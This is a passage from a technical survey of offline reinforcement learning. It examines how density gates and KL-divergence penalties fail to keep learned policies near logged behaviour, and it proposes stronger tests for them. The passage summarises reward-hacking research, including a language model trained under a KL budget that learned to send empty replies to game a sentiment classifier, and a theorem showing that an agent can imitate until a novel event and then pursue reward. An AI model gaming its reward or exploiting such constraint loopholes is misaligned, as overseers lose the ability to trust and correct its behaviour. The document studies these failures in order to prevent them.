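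Wu and colleagues, whose method is SPOT, plotted the log density of trained policies' actions for four values of λ and found that a smaller λ gave many more low-density actions. They computed the densities with SPOT's own autoencoder, though with 500 samples per estimate for accuracy, so a false accept would count as a well-supported action in that plot. A more informative experiment kept the density penalty but replaced TD3 with a different training algorithm, Soft Actor-Critic, and the policies suffered severe extrapolation error on AntMaze. The replacement changed how the policy searched and how its errors spread, which suggests that a gate's reliability depends on the optimizer used with it.

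*Mildly Conservative Regularized Evaluation for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2025) plots 51,200 actions from each of several trained policies against the same number of logged actions in two dimensions. On a log of random behavior from the running robot, nearly all of one older method's actions were out of distribution, as were most of TD3+BC's. On a more varied log, every method's actions overlapped the data. This comparison doesn't involve a density gate. The plot also leaves out the states, so it can't show whether an action had support in the state where the policy took it.

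*Beyond Penalization*, the 2026 paper that scores states and actions with diffusion models, avoids the need for a second estimate in one experiment. The experiment is a navigation task where the state is a position and the action is a step size, so every combination can be scored. The diffusion detector separated logged from unlogged pairs across the whole space, while an autoencoder and two uncertainty estimates did not. Scoring every combination would expose any false accept an optimizer could find, but it is not possible with six action dimensions.

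### When gradient steps never reach the false region

The problem may well be smaller in practice than the false-bump table suggests, because the table gives the highest points of J, which gradient ascent does not necessarily find. At λ = 0.5, a deep valley separates the two peaks. J falls from 0.94 at a = 0.1 to about −4.0 at a = 0.55 before it rises to 2.80. A policy that starts at any logged action climbs to 0.1 and stays there, even though J is about three times as high at the second peak. The valley exists because the penalty grows steeply just outside the data.

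Small regions that the gate wrongly accepts also attract actions only from a short distance. Policy optimization moves any action above about 0.55 into the bump of width 0.05. An equally high bump of width 0.001, which contains only 0.02% of the model's probability, attracts an action from below only if the action is within about 0.008 of the bump's center.

The protection depends on conditions that training does not guarantee. With Q̂ = 5a, the valley disappears if λ is below about 0.097, and the policy then climbs from the logged actions to the bump. At λ = 0.5, the valley disappears if Q̂ becomes steeper than about 26 per unit of action. Value estimates can grow a lot during training, and *BRAC+* (2021) proves that, under mild assumptions, they can diverge even when a penalty keeps the policy near the logged behavior. A policy network also starts from random weights, so its first action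 in some states may already be on the far side of the valley.

Methods that sample candidates from the fitted model can draw actions from a false bump without crossing the low-density region around it. *Beyond Penalization* estimates the best supported action by drawing ten candidates and keeping the one with the highest Q-value. If a false bump held 1% of the model's probability, ten draws would include an action from it about 10% of the time, and a hundred draws about 63% of the time.

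Nikulin, Kurenkov and colleagues (2023) show in *Anti-Exploration by Random Network Distillation* how much the shape of the penalty matters. They use two networks to score how unfamiliar a state-action pair is. One has fixed random weights, and the other learns to predict its output on logged pairs, so the prediction error is high for unfamiliar pairs. The score separated logged actions from random and noisy ones well. They then removed the Q-function and trained a policy only to make the score low, with a bonus for varied actions, on three simulated robots.

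The policy failed with all but one of the network designs that Nikulin and colleagues tried. Its penalty stayed much higher than that of logged actions, and its distance to the logged actions sometimes grew during training. Gradient steps could not reach even the truly familiar region. A penalty this hard to optimize might also keep a policy out of regions the gate wrongly accepts, but only by ruining the policy. Nikulin and colleagues also reported poor benchmark scores for the basic design.

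The exception was a design in which the state rescales and shifts the network's internal signals for the action. With it, the policy reached a low penalty and moved close to the logged actions. Distance to the logged actions does not depend on the score, so this is evidence that an optimizer can minimize a learned familiarity penalty without ending up in a false region. However, the test did not include the Q-function, which makes the false region worth more than the real one in the false-bump example.

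## How far a divergence penalty holds the policy back

Many methods penalize the policy's divergence from the behavior-density model instead of checking each action against a threshold. The usual penalty is KL(π‖π̂_β), which has two parts:

KL(π‖π̂_β) = −E_{a∼π}[log π̂_β(a|s)] − H(π)

The first part of the divergence penalty is SPOT's density penalty, averaged over the policy's actions. The second part, the entropy H(π), rewards the policy for spreading out its actions. The divergence penalty therefore depends on the same learned density as a gate, and it limits how far the policy moves from the model, not from the clinicians or operators the model imitates.

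### What it costs to move into a false bump

The distance to the real behavior policy differs from the penalty by one term:

KL(π‖π_β) = KL(π‖π̂_β) + E_{a∼π}[log π̂_β(a|s)/π_β(a|s)]

The extra term is the average amount by which the model overstates the log density at the learned policy's actions. Maximum likelihood fitting keeps the reverse divergence, KL(π_β‖π̂_β), small, but this does not bound the extra term on actions the behavior policy never takes.

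In the false-bump model, the bump holds 1% of the model's probability, so a policy that matches the bump's distribution has a divergence penalty of at most ln 100, or 4.6 nats. Its divergence from the real behavior policy is 32.3 nats. If the behavior policy had zero density near 0.8, that divergence would be infinite, but the penalty would still be at most 4.6 nats.

Useful changes inside the support can be penalized as heavily as moving entirely to the bump. A policy that keeps the logged spread of 0.1 and shifts its mean to 0.3, the edge of the support, incurs a penalty of 4.5 nats. No limit on the divergence separates the two moves by a useful margin. Occasional visits to the bump are penalized even less, at 0.14 nats for a policy that goes there a tenth of the time. Improving the density model helps only slowly, since shrinking the bump's share from 1% to 0.1% adds 2.3 nats to the penalty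 for moving there entirely.

Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024) prove in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* that KL(π‖π_β) can be infinite however small KL(π‖π̂_β) and KL(π_β‖π̂_β) are. Suppose clinicians never give a certain treatment to a certain kind of patient, and the fitted model gives it a probability of 0.5%. For these patients, KL(π_β‖π̂_β) is then only 0.005 nats. A policy that copies the model exactly pays no penalty, yet it gives the treatment to one such patient in 200, which makes KL(π‖π_β) infinite.

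### Why an ideal learner has false bumps too

Cohen and colleagues argue that more data or a better network would not remove all of the bumps, because even an ideal learner would keep some. Their ideal learner is Solomonoff induction, which considers every program that could have generated the demonstrator's actions. It gives each program a starting weight of 2^(−length), with length in bits, so shorter programs count for more. It then shifts weight toward the programs that predict the data best. No computer can run this procedure exactly.

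In their setting, trusted people choose the first actions and a reward-maximizing agent takes over, with a limit on its total KL divergence from the learner's predictions. The theorem concerns an event E that has never happened before. When E first happens, some policy earns nearly the highest achievable reward while its divergence from the learner, over the whole remaining lifetime, stays below

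Δ = K(U) + K(E) + K(vξ) + d bits

Here K of an object is the length of the shortest program that computes it, U is the reward function, v is the value the policy must exceed, ξ is the probability the learner gave to the history so far, and d is a small constant. One bit is 0.69 nats.

The proof constructs the false bump by pairing each program that imitates the demonstrator with a second one that behaves identically until E happens and then pursues reward. The second program needs at most Δ extra bits, so it starts with at least 2^(−Δ) times the weight of the first. Until E happens, the two programs make the same predictions, so the data do not change the ratio of their weights. When E does happen, programs that pursue reward therefore hold at least 2^(−Δ) of the learner's total weight. A policy that behaves like the second program incurs a divergence penalty of at most Δ bits.

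If Δ were 100 bits, the total divergence would be 69 nats, whether the agent then acted for a thousand steps or a million. A budget of 0.001 nats per step allows 1,000 nats over a million steps, far more than the agent would need. The agent can also imitate the learner, which adds no divergence, until something new happens, and use its budget then.

The amount of training data does not appear in the bound. More data helps only because more of the simple events have then occurred, so the simplest one yet to occur is more complex. Cohen and colleagues prove that this complexity grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity.

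KL divergence is still a better choice than some alternatives. Total variation distance measures how much probability the policy moves, regardless of how unlikely the new actions were. Under a limit on it, only the actions with the highest estimated value gain probability, even if the distance is measured from the demonstrator itself rather than from a model. A KL limit at least rules out any action to which the model gives a probability of exactly zero.

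### A teacher that learned to say nothing

Cohen and colleagues tested part of this argument on Mixtral, a language model trained only to predict text. The model wrote both sides of a conversation between a teacher and a student. The researchers trained the teacher's side by reinforcement learning, with the original Mixtral as the reference policy. A small classifier scored the positive sentiment of the student's replies from 0 to 1, and this score was the reward. Each conversation lasted 256 tokens (words or pieces of words).

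A fixed KL penalty per token was hard to tune. Once the agent found a strategy with a high reward, the reward outweighed the penalty, and a penalty large enough to prevent this kept the agent from learning at all. The policy network was therefore designed so that its divergence over a whole conversation could not exceed a budget of 10 or 20 nats.

With a limit of 20 nats, the teacher learned to send empty replies. The student then did the same, and the classifier scored each empty reply as neutral, at 0.5. Most of the divergence came in the first few turns. After that, Mixtral itself was likely to continue the pattern of silence, so further empty replies added little divergence. The teacher also switched from double to single spacing, which fitted more replies into the conversation. With a limit of 10 nats, it used nearly all the allowed divergence on the same change but could not make every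 reply empty.

GPT-3.5-turbo, another language model, compared pairs of transcripts. The table gives the share of comparisons that each side won.

| Comparison | Judged better | Judged more complex or unpredictable |
|---|---|---|
| 20 nats against untrained model | 11.3% to 88.7% | 4.0% to 96.0% |
| 10 nats against untrained model | 15.3% to 84.7% | 29.0% to 71.0% |
| 20 nats against 10 nats | 17.7% to 82.3% | 14.3% to 85.7% |

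If the model produces a behavior in one conversation out of 22,000, a policy that always produces it diverges from the model by about 10 nats. Cohen and colleagues doubt that even one in 22,000 real conversations has a teacher who keeps answering a student with silence. If they are right, the agent was more than 10 nats from the people who wrote the training text while staying within 10 nats of the model. The false-bump example shows the same gap, but here the evidence is a judgment about real conversations, not a measurement.

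Doubling the length of the conversation while keeping the total divergence budget the same halved the budget per token. Empty replies were still about as frequent as before at 10 nats, and more frequent at 20. A policy can therefore change its behavior completely even when the divergence per step is low.

The experiment is narrower than the theorem. Mixtral is not a Bayesian learner, and it is now far behind the strongest models. Cohen and colleagues wrote in 2024 that existing systems were too weak to show the predicted failure in full. They also did not test one step of the argument, that strategies close to the maximum reward have short descriptions. Silence is simple and probably close to the maximum for this reward, but its simplicity does not come from being close to the maximum. Each budget has only three runs, and they discarded a fourth at 10 nats that had learned to earn much less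 reward.

Their statement that all leading language models train with a KL penalty also needs an update. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) reports that some recent training recipes omit the penalty.

### Taking the lowest plausible probability

Cohen and colleagues propose keeping the penalty but replacing the model with a pessimistic imitator, an idea from *Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (2021). An ordinary Bayesian learner averages the predictions of all its candidate models, so an action keeps some probability if any candidate with some weight allows it. A pessimistic imitator instead gives each action the lowest probability that any plausible candidate assigns to it.

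The imitator ranks candidates from highest to lowest weight and keeps one as plausible if its weight is at least α times the combined weight of itself and all those ranked above it. With weights of 0.6, 0.3, 0.08 and 0.02 and α = 0.1, it keeps only the first two. It drops the third because 0.08 is less than 0.1 × 0.98 = 0.098.

Suppose the two plausible candidates are the true behavior policy and the false-bump model. At a = 0.8, the lower of their two log densities is the true policy's, −30.6, so taking the minimum removes the bump. The minimum of the two densities integrates to about 0.99, and with the remaining probability of about 1%, the imitator asks a person what to do.

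The guarantee follows in two steps. If α is below δ times the starting weight of the true demonstrator, then with probability at least 1 − δ the true demonstrator is always among the plausible candidates. In that case the pessimistic probability of every action is at most the true one, and so

KL(π‖pessimistic imitator) ≥ KL(π‖π_β)

A policy with a divergence budget of b nats from the imitator therefore stays within b nats of the real behavior. The imitator gives probability zero to any action the demonstrator would never take, so no finite budget lets the policy take that action.

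The first drawback is that the agent may have to ask for help or stop, because the imitator may assign almost no probability to any action when the candidate models disagree about everything. *Fully General Online Imitation Learning* proves that the sum over all time of the cube of the asking probability is finite, so that probability can exceed 10% at only finitely many steps. But the imitator in that proof keeps learning from the demonstrator's answers. An agent whose model was frozen after training on a fixed log would keep asking about the same gaps in the log.

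The guarantee also holds only if the true demonstrator is among the candidates and has a known lower limit on its starting weight. If that weight is tiny, α must be tiny too, and the imitator keeps many more candidates that can rule out an action. Nobody knows how to compute the method at scale, so Cohen and colleagues report no experiment with it. They suggest an ensemble of models as a possible approximation but hesitate to endorse it where mistakes could be catastrophic. They also expect any penalty of this kind to limit performance, because it discourages good actions that no person would have taken.

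A follow-up, *Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents* (Ebtekar and Cohen, 2026), drops the divergence penalty. It describes an agent whose real rewards lie between 0 and 1 but which considers rewards as low as −L possible. After a long run of good rewards, the agent can gain little by trying something new and could lose a lot. Suppose L is 100 and the agent's best plan offers a reward of 1 with probability 98% and −100 from then on with probability 2%. The expected value is −1.02. A trusted mentor takes over whenever the expected value is −1 or lower.

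Ebtekar and Cohen prove that their agent eventually does about as well as its best mentor at almost all times, and that simple unprecedented events first happen while a mentor, not the optimizer, is in control. The agent builds on the same idealized learner, and a mentor must also take over at random times to explore. An offline learner could use the idea only after deployment.

### Value errors with heavy tails

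A KL penalty can fail even if the density model is perfect. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) splits the reward that the agent maximizes, U, into the true value V and an error X, so U = X + V. Whether the penalty fails depends on how often the reference policy's actions have very large errors. A distribution has a heavy tail if the probability of exceeding x falls more slowly than any exponential function of x.

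When rewards are heavy-tailed, a policy can raise its average reward by any amount while its KL divergence from the reference policy stays close to zero. Suppose the reference policy's reward exceeds x with probability 1/x², so it exceeds 10,000 once in 100 million tries. A policy that exceeds 10,000 once in a thousand tries gains about 10 on average, with a divergence of about 0.01 nats. A policy that exceeds a million once in 100,000 tries gains the same 10 with a divergence of about 0.00015 nats. If the reference policy's rewards followed a standard normal distribution instead, the first policy's divergence would be about 50,000 nats.

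If the error is heavy-tailed and the true value is not, some policies therefore earn an arbitrarily high proxy reward at low divergence while being no better than the reference policy. But if both are light-tailed and independent, and the true value has no upper limit, Kwa and colleagues prove that loosening the penalty raises the true value without limit. They concede that independence probably fails in practice. They also note that training may not find the useless policies, which are only one family of high-scoring policies.

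One paper tested whether rewards for language models are heavy-tailed or light-tailed by sampling text and scoring it with two reward models, which are networks that learn to predict human ratings. The scores mostly looked light-tailed. The paper then describes a search for token sequences with the highest possible scores. A policy that used the best one 1% of the time would have a divergence of 13.35 nats and gain about 0.02 in average reward. The search could not cover every sequence, so a heavy tail may still exist.

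In offline reinforcement learning, the error X corresponds to the Q-function's error. Two ordinary safeguards limit this failure. For discrete actions, a threshold on the true probability rejects any action that the behavior policy takes once in 100 million tries, whereas a KL penalty averages over actions and lets a rare one through. The second safeguard is to limit the Q-function to possible values. In the sepsis example, no value can exceed 100, so an action that the policy takes once in a thousand tries could add at most 0.1 to the policy's average value. Kwa and colleagues point out that a bounded reward prevents the effect.

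Another option is a divergence that punishes large probability ratios more. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards*, use the Rényi divergence, which for an order α above 1 is

D_α(π‖π_0) = 1/(α−1) · log E_{a∼π_0}[(π(a)/π_0(a))^α]

(The order α is unrelated to the cutoff of the pessimistic imitator.) They prove that a fixed Rényi budget limits the reward gain for a wide class of heavy tails, though not for tails as heavy as the 1/x² in the example. In their language-model experiments, the relationship between the training reward and a stronger evaluator's score was unstable under a KL penalty and smoother at higher orders. They had to make the rewards heavy-tailed because they, too, found that ordinary reward models looked light-tailed. Guarantees for KL penalties still tend to assume light tails, and *Online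 KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning with Function Approximation under Misspecification* (2026) leaves the heavy-tailed case to future work.

The change does little to keep the policy out of a false bump. A policy that visits the bump a tenth of the time incurs a penalty of 0.60 nats at order 2 instead of 0.14. A policy that moves there entirely incurs 4.6 nats at every order, because the model's density in the bump is never less than a hundredth of the policy's.

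### Penalizing the states the policy reaches

The penalties so far compare actions state by state, but small differences in action can lead to very different states. Suppose a policy lowers every insulin dose by a tenth of a standard deviation. If doses are normally distributed, the penalty is 0.005 nats per dose. After 300 doses, the patient has missed an amount of insulin equal to 30 standard deviations of a single dose.

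Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, found this pattern in a simulator of patients with type 1 diabetes, with a reward that favored cheap insulin. One policy chose actions close to those of the base policy, yet its patients' glucose levels went far outside the healthy range. They therefore penalize differences in the occupancy measure, which is how often a policy visits each state and takes each action there:

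μ_π(s,a) = (1−γ) E_π[Σ_t γ^t · 1(s_t = s, a_t = a)]

Their theorem covers a proxy reward R̃ that has a correlation of r with the true reward R over the base policy's states and actions. Let ΔJ be the policy's improvement over the base policy in average true reward, ΔJ̃ the same for the proxy, and σ and σ̃ the standard deviations of the two rewards under the base policy. Then

ΔJ/σ ≥ (1/r) · [ΔJ̃/σ̃ − √((1−r²) · χ²(μ_π‖μ_base))]

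where χ² is the average, over the policy's visits, of μ_π/μ_base − 1. With r = 0.9, a proxy gain of one standard deviation and χ² = 1, the true reward must rise by at least 0.63 standard deviations. With χ² = 10 the bound is −0.42 and guarantees no improvement. The theorem requires the policy to avoid every state and action that the base policy never visits. Laidlaw and colleagues also prove that almost no penalty on action probabilities alone can give a general bound of this type.

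The table compares the penalties in four simulated settings where every policy was trained on a flawed reward. It shows the median true reward over five runs, and higher values are better. Traffic and glucose scores are in thousands.

| Setting | Base policy | No penalty | KL on actions | χ² on state-action occupancy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic control | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.33 | −1.15 |
| Pandemic policy | −12.26 | −29.57 | −12.20 | −11.17 |
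| Glucose control | −72.6 | −599.0 | −73.4 | −47.6 |
| Watering tomatoes in a grid world | 5.86 | 2.35 | 6.33 | 9.17 |

The action penalty prevented the collapse everywhere but brought essentially no improvement in pandemic policy and glucose control, while the occupancy penalty improved both. Each result uses the penalty weight that gave the best true reward, which a designer could not observe in practice. The two penalties are equivalent for a chatbot that gives a single reply, because the reply is one action and leads to no further states. For the chatbot, changing from KL to χ² raised the score only from 16.81 to 16.94, compared with 16.37 for the base model.

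Two later papers propose alternatives. In *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026) train the policy against the worst reward that has the assumed correlation with the proxy. Their method beat the occupancy penalty on worst-case return in every setting they tried. The correlation doesn't limit the reward where the reference policy never goes, so their guarantee also covers only policies that stay where the reference policy goes. In *Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL*, Opryshko, Jain and Gilitschenski (2026) do without a reference policy, because keeping updates close to one often lowers performance. Their agent learns from a new experience only if, by its current estimate of the return, doing so will not make its policy worse. The method needs starting data free of exploits, and the agent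 gathers the rest of its experience online.

The divergence is also harder to estimate offline. Laidlaw and colleagues use a discriminator that compares states from the base policy with states the current policy reaches, and they run the current policy to collect its states. A log doesn't contain those states, so an offline method would have to simulate them with a learned model of the environment, and the policy could exploit the model's errors. The discriminator's estimate can also be wrong where it has seen few examples. Laidlaw and colleagues developed their method for online training and left offline algorithms to future work.

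## How to test a density gate

A density gate needs to correctly classify the actions that policy optimization finds. Most published tests check it on logged actions with added random noise, which are much easier to reject.

### The noise test

A tester takes logged state-action pairs that the density model did not train on and adds random noise to copies of them to represent unsupported actions. The tester then computes the model's log density for both sets and reports two numbers.

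One metric is the AUC (the AUROC from the image experiments), which measures how well the scores rank logged pairs above noisy ones. The other is accuracy at the gate's threshold. If there are equal numbers of logged and noisy pairs, accuracy is the average of the share of logged pairs the gate accepts and the share of noisy pairs it rejects.

The AUC and accuracy can disagree because the AUC does not depend on the threshold. Suppose a test set has equal numbers of logged and noisy pairs, with logged pairs scoring evenly between −2 and 0 and noisy pairs between −6 and −4. The AUC is 100%. With a threshold of −3, accuracy is also 100%. With a threshold of −7, the gate accepts everything and accuracy is 50%. With a threshold of −1, it rejects half of the logged pairs and accuracy is 75%.

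### Gaussian against autoencoder

Han and colleagues tested whether the choice of density model matters for their method, ACPO, by running it with a Gaussian and with a conditional VAE on the nine D4RL locomotion datasets. The scores were similar on seven datasets, but the VAE did clearly worse on the walking robot's "medium" and "medium-replay" datasets.

To find out why, they added noise ξz to the logged actions, with z drawn from a standard normal distribution and ξ = 0.3. The autoencoder's log densities fell too little for the noisy actions, so it overestimated the likelihood of unlikely actions. The same happened with ξ at 0.1, 0.5 and 0.8. They showed this with plotted distributions and gave no AUC or error rate.

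Wu and colleagues had made the same swap in SPOT in 2022, and there the Gaussian did worse. The table sums their scores by dataset type.

| Datasets | SPOT with autoencoder | SPOT with Gaussian |
|---|---|---|
| Medium-expert (3) | 298.2 | 262.8 |
| Medium and medium-replay (6) | 474.8 | 477.5 |
| AntMaze (6) | 359.6 | 295.8 |

The whole locomotion loss comes from the medium-expert datasets, which mix actions from a mediocre controller and an expert one. Wu and colleagues attribute the loss to the Gaussian's lack of flexibility, and a single Gaussian does put its peak between two groups of actions, as in the driving example. But in ACPO the Gaussian performed about as well as the autoencoder on those datasets, so the data cannot fully explain the loss.

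SPOT's policy follows the gradient of the log density at its own action, so a false peak between two controllers' actions attracts the policy. ACPO trains its policy to imitate logged actions, with weights that depend on each action's estimated advantage and density. A false peak contains no logged actions, so it does not attract ACPO's policy in this way.

In ACPO, the density of unlogged actions matters mainly through λ, which falls when the average estimated log density of the policy's actions exceeds a threshold. If the autoencoder overstates their log density by 2 nats, the threshold of −0.7 that Han and colleagues use for the walking robot is effectively −2.7. This would explain why overestimating the density of noisy actions does damage in ACPO, while a misplaced density peak does more damage in SPOT. Neither paper tested this explanation. If it is right, a density model that passes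 in one algorithm still needs testing in another.

### Five density models in one method

Tumay and colleagues made the broadest comparison, testing five density models in their method, GORMPO. Each model scores pairs of next state and action from a learned simulator, so a low score can reflect a simulator error as well as an unsupported action. The score also ignores the current state. The results therefore apply only partly to a gate built on π̂_β(a|s).

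The five models were a kernel estimate over the 100 nearest logged pairs, a VAE, a RealNVP normalizing flow, a diffusion model and a continuous flow. Each model's threshold was the 1st percentile of its scores on validation data. For the noise test, Tumay and colleagues added noise with mean μ to every state and action value in five recorded runs. A larger μ makes the noisy pairs easier to detect.

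No model was best on every dataset. The continuous flow was best on a medical dataset, though the others came close. The VAE was best on the running robot, and RealNVP on the hopping and walking robots. The diffusion model had the worst AUC on the robot data because it assigned nearly the same likelihood to clean and noisy pairs.

Two of the models ranked pairs well but lost accuracy at the threshold. The kernel estimate had a high AUC, but its accuracy was close to chance. The continuous flow accepted only about half of the clean robot pairs and rejected nearly all the noisy ones, for an accuracy of about 75%. A threshold at the 1st percentile should accept about 99% of clean pairs, so the test runs must have scored quite differently from the validation data. Five runs are a small sample because neighboring steps in a run resemble each other.

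GORMPO's diffusion result conflicts with *Beyond Penalization*, where a diffusion model detected unfamiliar actions better than an autoencoder on every D4RL locomotion dataset tested. The two papers compute different scores. *Beyond Penalization* adds noise to an action, removes it in a single network pass and measures how far the result is from the original. GORMPO approximates a likelihood by summing terms from 20 to 50 of about 1,000 noise levels. A test result therefore applies only to the score tested, not to diffusion models in general.

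*Beyond Penalization* also found that the best threshold depends on the log. A strict percentile worked better on the narrow medium-expert data, and a looser one worked better on more varied data. The paper compared thresholds by the trained policy's score in the simulator, which someone with only a log could not compute.

### What happened when policies trained against them

The medical task was to wean patients with cardiogenic shock, in which the heart pumps too little blood, off a mechanical heart pump. The log covers 379 patients, and the policy sets the pump to one of eight levels. Tumay and colleagues evaluated the policies in a learned simulator of patients. (The pump's manufacturer funded part of the work and employs one of the researchers.)

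All five density models had done well on this dataset's noise test, but during policy training the penalties from the VAE and the diffusion model stayed at zero for all 200,000 steps. An untrained policy should produce at least some unfamiliar simulated pairs, so some penalties should have been above zero. With a zero penalty, GORMPO is the same as its base algorithm, MBPO, which has no support check. The resulting policies kept patients less stable than the policy trained with the continuous flow.

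On the hopping robot, a better detector did not produce a better policy. Tumay and colleagues made the coverage sparse by removing 22% of a medium-expert log, all from one region of actions and rewards. They ran GORMPO on two base algorithms, MBPO and MOBILE. MOBILE already lowers value estimates where several learned simulators disagree. The table gives the mean score and standard deviation over three seeds.

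| Density model | GORMPO on MOBILE | GORMPO on MBPO |
|---|---|---|
| None (base algorithm) | 95.2 ± 24.5 | 4.8 ± 3.2 |
| Kernel estimate | 95.2 ± 30.0 | 8.9 ± 12.9 |
| VAE | 113.0 ± 0.5 | 2.3 ± 0.7 |
| RealNVP | 95.5 ± 29.8 | 10.0 ± 9.0 |
| Diffusion | 113.0 ± 0.6 | 14.1 ± 8.7 |
| Continuous flow | 112.9 ± 0.6 | 5.1 ± 3.9 |

RealNVP, the best detector, added almost nothing to MOBILE, while the diffusion model, the weakest by AUC, reached 113.0. Tumay and colleagues suggest that the diffusion model's very low likelihoods pushed the penalty close to its maximum of 1. The model's average log density on test data was about −355,000. On that scale, almost any pair below the threshold is more than 3 nats below it, and tanh(3) is 0.995.

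A penalty near 1 everywhere cannot separate familiar state-action pairs from unfamiliar ones, so it does not detect support. It lowers every simulated reward by about λ and leaves the logged rewards unchanged, so training probably relies more on the log, which is a form of caution.

A single low run may also explain the gap between 95.5 and 113.0. Two runs at 113 and one at about 60 would give RealNVP's mean and standard deviation.

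Tumay and colleagues give weak evidence for their conclusion that better detection generally gives better policies, except when the environment is hard to predict. With MOBILE, the best detector beat the base algorithm by 2 points on both the running robot (106.0 against 104.0) and the walking robot (118.0 against 116.0), about the size of the variation between seeds. They also tuned λ separately for each density model by running policies in the simulator, which can compensate for a poor detector. The clearest gain was with MBPO on the running robot, where the VAE, RealNVP, the diffusion model and the continuous flow all raised the score from 63.7 to between 80 and 90.

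### Why noise misses optimized actions

The false-bump model shows how little a noise test can reveal. Suppose a tester keeps the threshold that accepts 99.7% of logged actions and adds noise with ξ = 0.3, as Han and colleagues did, to half the actions. The table compares a gate that uses the true density with one that uses the false-bump model.

| Test | True density | False-bump model |
|---|---|---|
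| Held-out log-likelihood | 0.884 | 0.874 |
| AUC on noisy actions | 80.5% | 80.5% |
| Accuracy at the threshold | 67.0% | 66.7% |
| Highest-valued action accepted, with Q̂ = 5a | 0.3 | 0.855 |

The AUC is the same because only 0.6% of the noisy actions land in the bump, and those still score lower than nearly all the logged actions. Accuracy drops by only 0.3 points for the same reason. Only the last test, which searches for the accepted action with the highest estimated value, exposes the bump.

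The true density reaches only 67% accuracy because about two thirds of the noisy actions are still within three standard deviations of the mean. These actions have support, so the gate is right to accept them, but the test counts each acceptance as an error. Larger noise reduces this problem and makes the test easier, but it also pushes many actions past the robot's physical limits, producing actions that no policy could take.

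With six action dimensions, noise would almost never land in the false region, for the same reason that random search rarely finds it.

The noise in GORMPO's test covers even less of the space. Because μ is the same for every value, the noise moves each pair in roughly one direction, increasing all 23 numbers for the running robot together. The test would miss a false region in any other direction.

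### When the gate's own model grades the policy

A tester can avoid artificial noise by examining the actions of a trained policy, but then needs a way to determine which of those actions have support. Wu and colleagues used SPOT's own autoencoder for this in their plot of policies trained with different values of λ.

This check is circular because the policies were trained to score well on the same autoencoder. In the false-bump example, the optimized action a = 0.825 would pass, with a log density of −2.65 under the model. Using 500 samples per estimate, as Wu and colleagues did, brings the estimate closer to the autoencoder's own density but does not correct errors in that density. The plot shows that the penalty moved the policy toward actions to which the autoencoder assigns high density.

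Wu and colleagues also used the same autoencoder to compare SPOT with five other methods. They measured how strictly each policy obeyed the support constraint by the 5th percentile of its log densities, then plotted return against strictness. SPOT had the highest return at every level of strictness. But only SPOT's policies had trained against this autoencoder, so the comparison could overstate how well they stayed within the support.

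A density gate can be checked against a separate test based on distance to logged actions. In *RAMAC*, Fukazawa, Mundada and Soltani (2025) ran trained policies in a simulator and compared each action with logged actions from similar states. They flagged an action if its distance to the nearest logged action was more than three times the median distance. On three medium-expert datasets, this test flagged about 1% of the actions of their own method, RADAC, which combines imitation of the log with an objective that avoids the worst returns.

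An older method, ORAAC, takes an action from a model of the behavior policy and adds a learned correction of limited size. The detector flagged 6% to 29% of ORAAC's actions, and 19% to 35% when its behavior model was a diffusion model. RADAC also ranked ahead of ORAAC under other detectors.

Neither method uses a density gate, so these figures don't measure false accepts. The same kind of grading would suit a gate, though, because the detector was not used to train the policies and was applied to states they reached.

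### A stronger procedure

The following procedure is a proposal. Parts of it appear in the studies above, but none of them carries out the whole of it.

1. **Freeze the gate and optimize against it.** Fix the density model and the threshold as they will be in use. At perhaps 1,000 held-out logged states, search for the action that maximizes the method's real objective, whether that is a penalty or a hard filter. Repeat the search with Q-functions from several points in training, since each one has different errors.

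The search needs many starting points, because gradient steps from a logged action may never reach a false region. In the false-bump example with λ = 0.5, 22.5% of starting points between −1 and 1 lead to the bump, so 20 random starts have about a 99% chance of finding it. Random starts are much less effective in six dimensions, so the search should also start from samples of the density model and from the trained policy's actions.

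2. **Grade the actions with other estimators.** Use at least two that differ in kind from the gate, such as a nearest-neighbor distance and a classifier, and fit them to a part of the log that the gate did not use. Set each one to reject 1% of held-out logged actions. If it then rejects 300 of 1,000 optimized actions, where about 10 would be normal, the gate is probably accepting unsupported actions. Agreement is weaker evidence than disagreement, because all the estimators learn from similar data and may share the same errors.

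   If the log came from a program that the tester still has, the true density is available and can replace the estimators.

3. **Check true outcomes where a simulator exists.** Reset the simulator to the state, take the optimized action, follow the policy afterward and compare the return with the Q-value. This measures harm, and an unsupported action can still turn out well. A gate that accepts many unsupported actions with accurate values is less urgent to fix than one that accepts a few with values that are far too high. A learned simulator is a poor substitute because it has errors in the same regions as the Q-function.

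4. **Repeat at unseen states.** Remove a whole group from the log before fitting anything, such as all patients with kidney failure or one wing of a maze, and run the search at the removed states. Every accepted action there is a false accept, so the figure to report is the share of these states at which the gate accepts any action at all. A threshold that is too low can push that share to 100%.

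5. **Record how often the gate fires during training.** Log the share of proposed actions that it rejects, along with the spread of the penalty. A penalty that stays at zero, as on the medical data, or close to its maximum, as Tumay and colleagues suspect for the hopping robot, does not distinguish between actions. Mixing a few held-out logged pairs and a few clearly foreign ones into each batch shows which it is. A working gate accepts the first group and rejects the second throughout training.

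The results should include the length of the search, because extending it can add false accepts but not remove them. If the search finds none at 1,000 independent states, the false-accept rate at similar states is below about 0.3% with 95% confidence, but only for that optimizer and search length. If the rate is still rising when the search ends, the measured rate is a lower bound.

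## Repairs to the density model

When a gate accepts unsupported actions, an engineer can change the density model before changing the policy or the optimizer. Each of the usual changes removes one source of false accepts, but none reliably removes both the errors at unseen states and the errors that policy optimization finds.

### Adding the state to the score

A conditional density π̂_β(a|s) integrates to 1 in every state, so it can be high in a state unlike any in the log. One repair is to fit a second model p̂(s) to the logged states and accept an action only when

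log p̂(s) + log π̂_β(a|s) > τ

Adding the log density of the state to the log density of the action given the state gives the log of their joint density. If both models are accurate, this sum is low wherever the dataset has no samples.

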